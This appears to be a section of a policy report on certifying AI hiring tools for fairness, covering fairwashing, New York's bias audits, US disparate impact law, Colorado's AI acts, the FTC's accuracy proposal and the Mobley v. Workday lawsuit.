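Fairwashing means making an unfair system look fair, for example with a seal, and it can be done without false figures. A company could pick the most flattering metric, pool its positions, or commission several audits and publish only the best. It could then tell customers that its tool "passed", and may even believe it. The experiments on labels suggest that such a company would gain trust, and Edelman's comparison shows that weak checks can attract the companies that most need that trust. Neither shows how common fairwashing is among AI vendors, and an outsider can rarely distinguish deception from carelessness.

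New York's audits show that a limited test can easily lead to a broad claim. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had declared a failure. The law sets no pass mark, so the auditor applied its own standards. An employer that sees "passed" may stop looking for problems, which would leave applicants worse off than if there had been no audit.

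### Audits as evidence

Defenders of audits reply that even a weak one creates a record, which a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer can use later. One of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed made this argument, and employers' behaviour gives it some support. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. One employer, for unknown reasons, took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories.

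Wright and colleagues explain why a lawyer might advise a client to break the publication rule. At the top rate, a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the claimant. If employers hide audits for this reason, the audits do pose a legal threat, but those most useful to a claimant are also the least likely to be published. A promise not to use published audits against employers would lead them to publish more, but it would remove the legal threat that gives audits their force.

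Audit records also disappear, because the city keeps no public collection and some employers replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues saved copies and published their dataset, so lawyers and regulators can now compare results that would otherwise be scattered. The researchers recommend that employers submit every audit to the agency and keep old ones online.

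An audit can also affect people inside a company. One auditor described clients who first insisted that the data must be wrong, then despaired, and finally accepted that their tool had a problem. Another said that a written report helped ordinary staff see they could have a say in how their company used AI. These accounts come from people who sell audits, and they do not show that any tool became fairer. Nobody has measured whether discrimination in New York fell after 2023, and because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, researchers do not know which employers to compare.

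*Mobley v. Workday*, the largest current lawsuit over automated hiring, shows another limit of these records. It is an age discrimination case against a maker of hiring software, with about 15,000 people in the group action. In November 2026, Workday asked the court to split the action into individual suits, and the hearing is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Local Law 144 requires figures only on sex, race and ethnicity, so even all the audits that New York employers have published might give a claimant no evidence of how the tools treat older applicants.

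## Whether lawmakers can settle the criterion

Requiring employers to publish their figures does not settle how bad a figure may be. A legislature could settle this by writing a criterion into the statute, which certifiers would then have to use. In the United States, Colorado came closest with a 2024 act, but repealed it before any of its duties took effect. The repeal was part of an older American dispute over whether an unequal result is evidence of discrimination.

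### Unequal results and unequal treatment

American employment law bans both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required a high school diploma and passing marks on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. In that state, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company could not show that either requirement had much to do with the work. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main statute on employment discrimination.

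Under this doctrine, applicants from group B would first point to the hiring tool's selection rates, which are 24% for them and 45% for group A. The employer would then have to prove that the tool is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The tool's equal true positive rates would help the employer, if the records of who is qualified are sound. Group B could still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt another tool that would serve it equally well with a smaller gap in selection rates. Like the European test, the doctrine allows unequal selection rates if there is a good reason for them.

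The best argument for the doctrine is that software has no motives. A tool that learned from biased ratings can repeat the bias even if nobody at the vendor or the employer wants it to, and a judge who looked only for intent would find none. The doctrine also forces the employer to show that the tool picks good workers, which an ordinary bias audit does not require.

On the rival view, only unequal treatment is discrimination. The hiring tool does not use ethnic origin and applies one cut-off to everybody, so it would be lawful whatever its impact ratio.

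The best argument for this view concerns the people who would lose from a correction. To reach a ratio of 0.8 without changing group A's recommendations, the tool would have to recommend 12 more people from B. It missed only four qualified people in B, so at least eight of the 12 would be unqualified. The employer could instead cut A's recommendations from 45 to 30, but then at least ten qualified people from A would lose theirs. Each of them could object that they lost an interview because of their ethnic origin, and better group averages would not answer that objection. The argument is much weaker if past managers underrated B, because some of the "unqualified" eight would then be good candidates.

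American law already gives this objection considerable weight. The 1991 amendments also forbid employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for the vacancies. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. Under the ruling, employers may still consider all groups while designing a test, before anyone takes it. So a vendor that compares several models before release and picks the one with the smallest gap is probably safer legally than an employer that discards a tool's results after seeing them, though *Ricci* was about written and oral exams, not software.

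A certifier testing for disparate impact would compare selection rates and ask for evidence that the scores predict good work. One testing for equal treatment would run paired tests and check that everyone faces the same cut-off. The hiring tool's selection rates are a warning sign of disparate impact, but the tool could easily pass the equal-treatment checks.

### The 2025 order against disparate impact

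On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". It makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", on the ground that fear of liability leads employers to balance their workforces by race. The order directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, and the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate impact liability.

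The order weakened one of the main enforcers, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which is the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints. The EEOC had published guidance on assessing the adverse impact of hiring software but later deleted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

A president cannot repeal a statute, however, so disparate impact stays in Title VII unless Congress removes it or the Supreme Court strikes it down. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they will mostly have to do so without the government's help.

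### Colorado's first act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which the use of an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people on grounds such as age, colour or disability. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination.

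Even this act did not specify a fairness metric. Its definition set no threshold, and the word "unlawful" meant that a gap counted only if another law already prohibited it. Most of the new requirements were procedural, including a yearly impact assessment and a risk management policy, which employers could model on ISO/IEC 42001. An employer could therefore have met one of its main duties by following a management standard that does not directly address fairness.

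The act's definition also exempted the use of AI to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Anyone who holds the equal-treatment view would see this exemption as permission to discriminate.

Colorado legislators postponed the start of the state's AI act from February to 30 June 2026 (Regulatory Oversight, 2025). On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court to challenge the act (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026), and the US Department of Justice supported the suit. On 27 April, the court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement act on 14 May, while the case was still pending, so the suit had not settled whether a state may impose such a duty.

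### What replaced it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or public benefits.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Dropped; existing discrimination law applies |
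| Risk management policy | Yes | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Yearly | Dropped |
| Notice that the system is in use | Yes | Kept |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data, human review if feasible | Description of the system's role within 30 days, correction of data, human review if "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement of these duties | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |
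| Discrimination claims against developer and deployer | No special rule | Fault divided according to each one's share |

A rejected applicant from group B will be able to learn the tool's name, its version and the kinds of personal data it used. She can correct a wrong date on her record, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If she gets a human review, the reviewer must have the authority to overrule the tool and must not simply default to its output. She would still not learn that the tool recommends her group about half as often as group A, because nobody has to calculate that. Developers must disclose a tool's known limitations and risks, but a developer that has never compared the groups may not know of a gap to disclose.

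The liability rules could matter more to certifiers than the notices do. A developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented or contracted for. If a certificate records the cut-off at which the certifier tested the tool, and the employer then changes that cut-off, the certificate would help to show whether the developer or the employer was at fault. The act also voids contract clauses that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a vendor cannot use its terms of sale to pass that risk to its customers.

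Neither complying with the act nor leaving the decision to software is a defence to a discrimination claim. Mills reports that Connecticut has also barred employers from using AI as a defence since October 2026.

Enforcement may be limited. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time position.

The department's draft rules of 6 October 2026 would fill in some of the detail. They would presume that a tool influenced a decision if a decision-maker saw its output about the applicant and the decision matched it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that a careful recruiter may reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but the employer could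 rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Without some presumption, an employer could avoid the act by maintaining that its recruiters really make the decisions, much as employers in New York can avoid Local Law 144.

The draft would also entitle applicants to see their own rank or score. Crenshaw warns that scores could help people reverse-engineer a model. A union or campaign group could also collect scores from many applicants to estimate the gap between groups, which the draft does not require anyone to measure.

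At a hearing on 26 October, consumer groups asked for stronger rules, while business groups wanted more time. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's suit. But that suit challenged the 2024 act, and the draft rules keep the January start date. The department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

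### The federal case against correcting outputs

In December 2025, a second executive order criticised Colorado's first act by name. It said such a law would make AI systems "produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups, as LexBlog quotes it. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, to explain when federal law overrides them.

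The FTC responded on 1 July 2026. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a system's output away from the accuracy they reasonably expect, even if it does so to obey a state law. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said federal law would impliedly preempt, or override, a state law such as Colorado's to the extent the two conflict.

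The theory might apply to the hiring tool as follows. An employer buys software that the vendor advertises as finding the best candidates. The vendor has quietly adjusted it to recommend more people from group B, so the employer does not get what was advertised. If the adjustment does lower the quality of the recommendations, this is a reasonable complaint, and a buyer would want to know.

The proposal is less convincing as a general account of bias correction. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the NCLC, a consumer law centre that represents low-income clients, accuses the FTC of falsely assuming that any attempt to remove bias makes a system less accurate. Some corrections do reduce accuracy, as Jiang and Dobriban's adjustments did. But the new target for the American health-care algorithm reduced its bias and made it better at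 identifying who was ill, so a regulator would be wrong to treat that change as "suppression of accuracy".

Colorado is also an odd example now, because the "recently revised" act that the FTC still cites requires notices, records, corrections and reviews but doesn't require developers to change a tool's outputs. Any pressure to narrow a gap comes from ordinary discrimination law, part of which is federal.

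The document is a proposal, and even a final policy statement would only state how the agency interprets the law and would not bind a court. Under the proposal, companies could avoid a charge of deception by truthfully disclosing that the system pursues aims its users would not otherwise expect. A certificate could serve as that disclosure if it named the metric, the adjustment and the effect on accuracy, but a badge reading only "fair" could not, and it might add to the alleged deception.

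### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got no offers. In 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024, the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue, as the blog Labor and Employment Law Insights recounts. The court accepted for the time being that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. The EEOC had largely supported Mobley in opposing dismissal, relying on the guidance it has since deleted.

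Mobley's federal case therefore rests on the doctrine that the government has stopped enforcing. Workday has tried to narrow that doctrine further, arguing in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate impact claim. Two federal appeals courts have read the law that way, according to HR Dive. The age claim was still in the case in November. In June, the judge also let claims under California law proceed, over Workday's objection that the applicants and jobs were in other states.

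The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two motions Workday filed in response on 10 November. The company calls itself a software vendor "that made none of the decisions", and points out that two companies built the three features in dispute and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the records contain no ages.

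Workday also says that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence in either direction, because most applications end in rejection or silence anywhere. The useful comparison would be between older and younger applicants at the 112 employers, but the ages needed to make it are missing.

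At the March hearing, the judge will consider whether the applicants can sue as groups, not whether the software discriminates. If a later judgment held vendors liable as agents, vendors would have a strong reason to test their tools before selling them. But the judgment would not give certifiers a metric, because the court would assess the gaps and the justification for them on the evidence in this case.

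### California's SB 813

Mills also reported in October 2026 that California had enacted SB 813, a bill on independent verification of AI. One news report is weak evidence that a bill has become law, so a certifier should check the official text before relying on it.

As introduced in 2025, the bill had little bearing on hiring tools. State-approved private bodies would have verified how developers control dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control. In return, developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage, but not over a lost job interview. Unless later amendments added discrimination, a model could pass this verification without anyone comparing how it treats two groups of applicants.

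### A mark for several countries

A vendor that wanted one fairness mark for India, Europe and the United States would face these disagreements. Suppose it rebalances the hiring tool's training data to pass under India's scoring method with all five metrics counted. A smaller gap in selection rates would help an employer answer a claim of indirect discrimination in Europe or disparate impact in the United States. But in the United States, an applicant from group A could allege that the vendor had deliberately biased the tool against his group, and under the FTC's theory the vendor would have to tell its customers what it had done.

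This risk is easy to overstate, because *Ricci* leaves room for designing a test to be fair before it is given, and federal opposition to disparate impact is set out in executive orders and a proposed statement that a later administration could withdraw. Separate cut-offs for each group are a more serious problem, because they are probably unlawful in both the United States and Europe. A mark that vendors could earn only by using separate cut-offs would require them to break the law in the places where they most wanted to use it.

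A worldwide mark would be safer if it required vendors to measure and publish the same figures everywhere but not to equalise any of them. Each country could then apply its own law to the results. Such a mark could not show that a tool is fair, or even lawful, and vendors with poor figures might not apply for it. The alternative is a separate version of the tool for each market, each with its own test and certificate.
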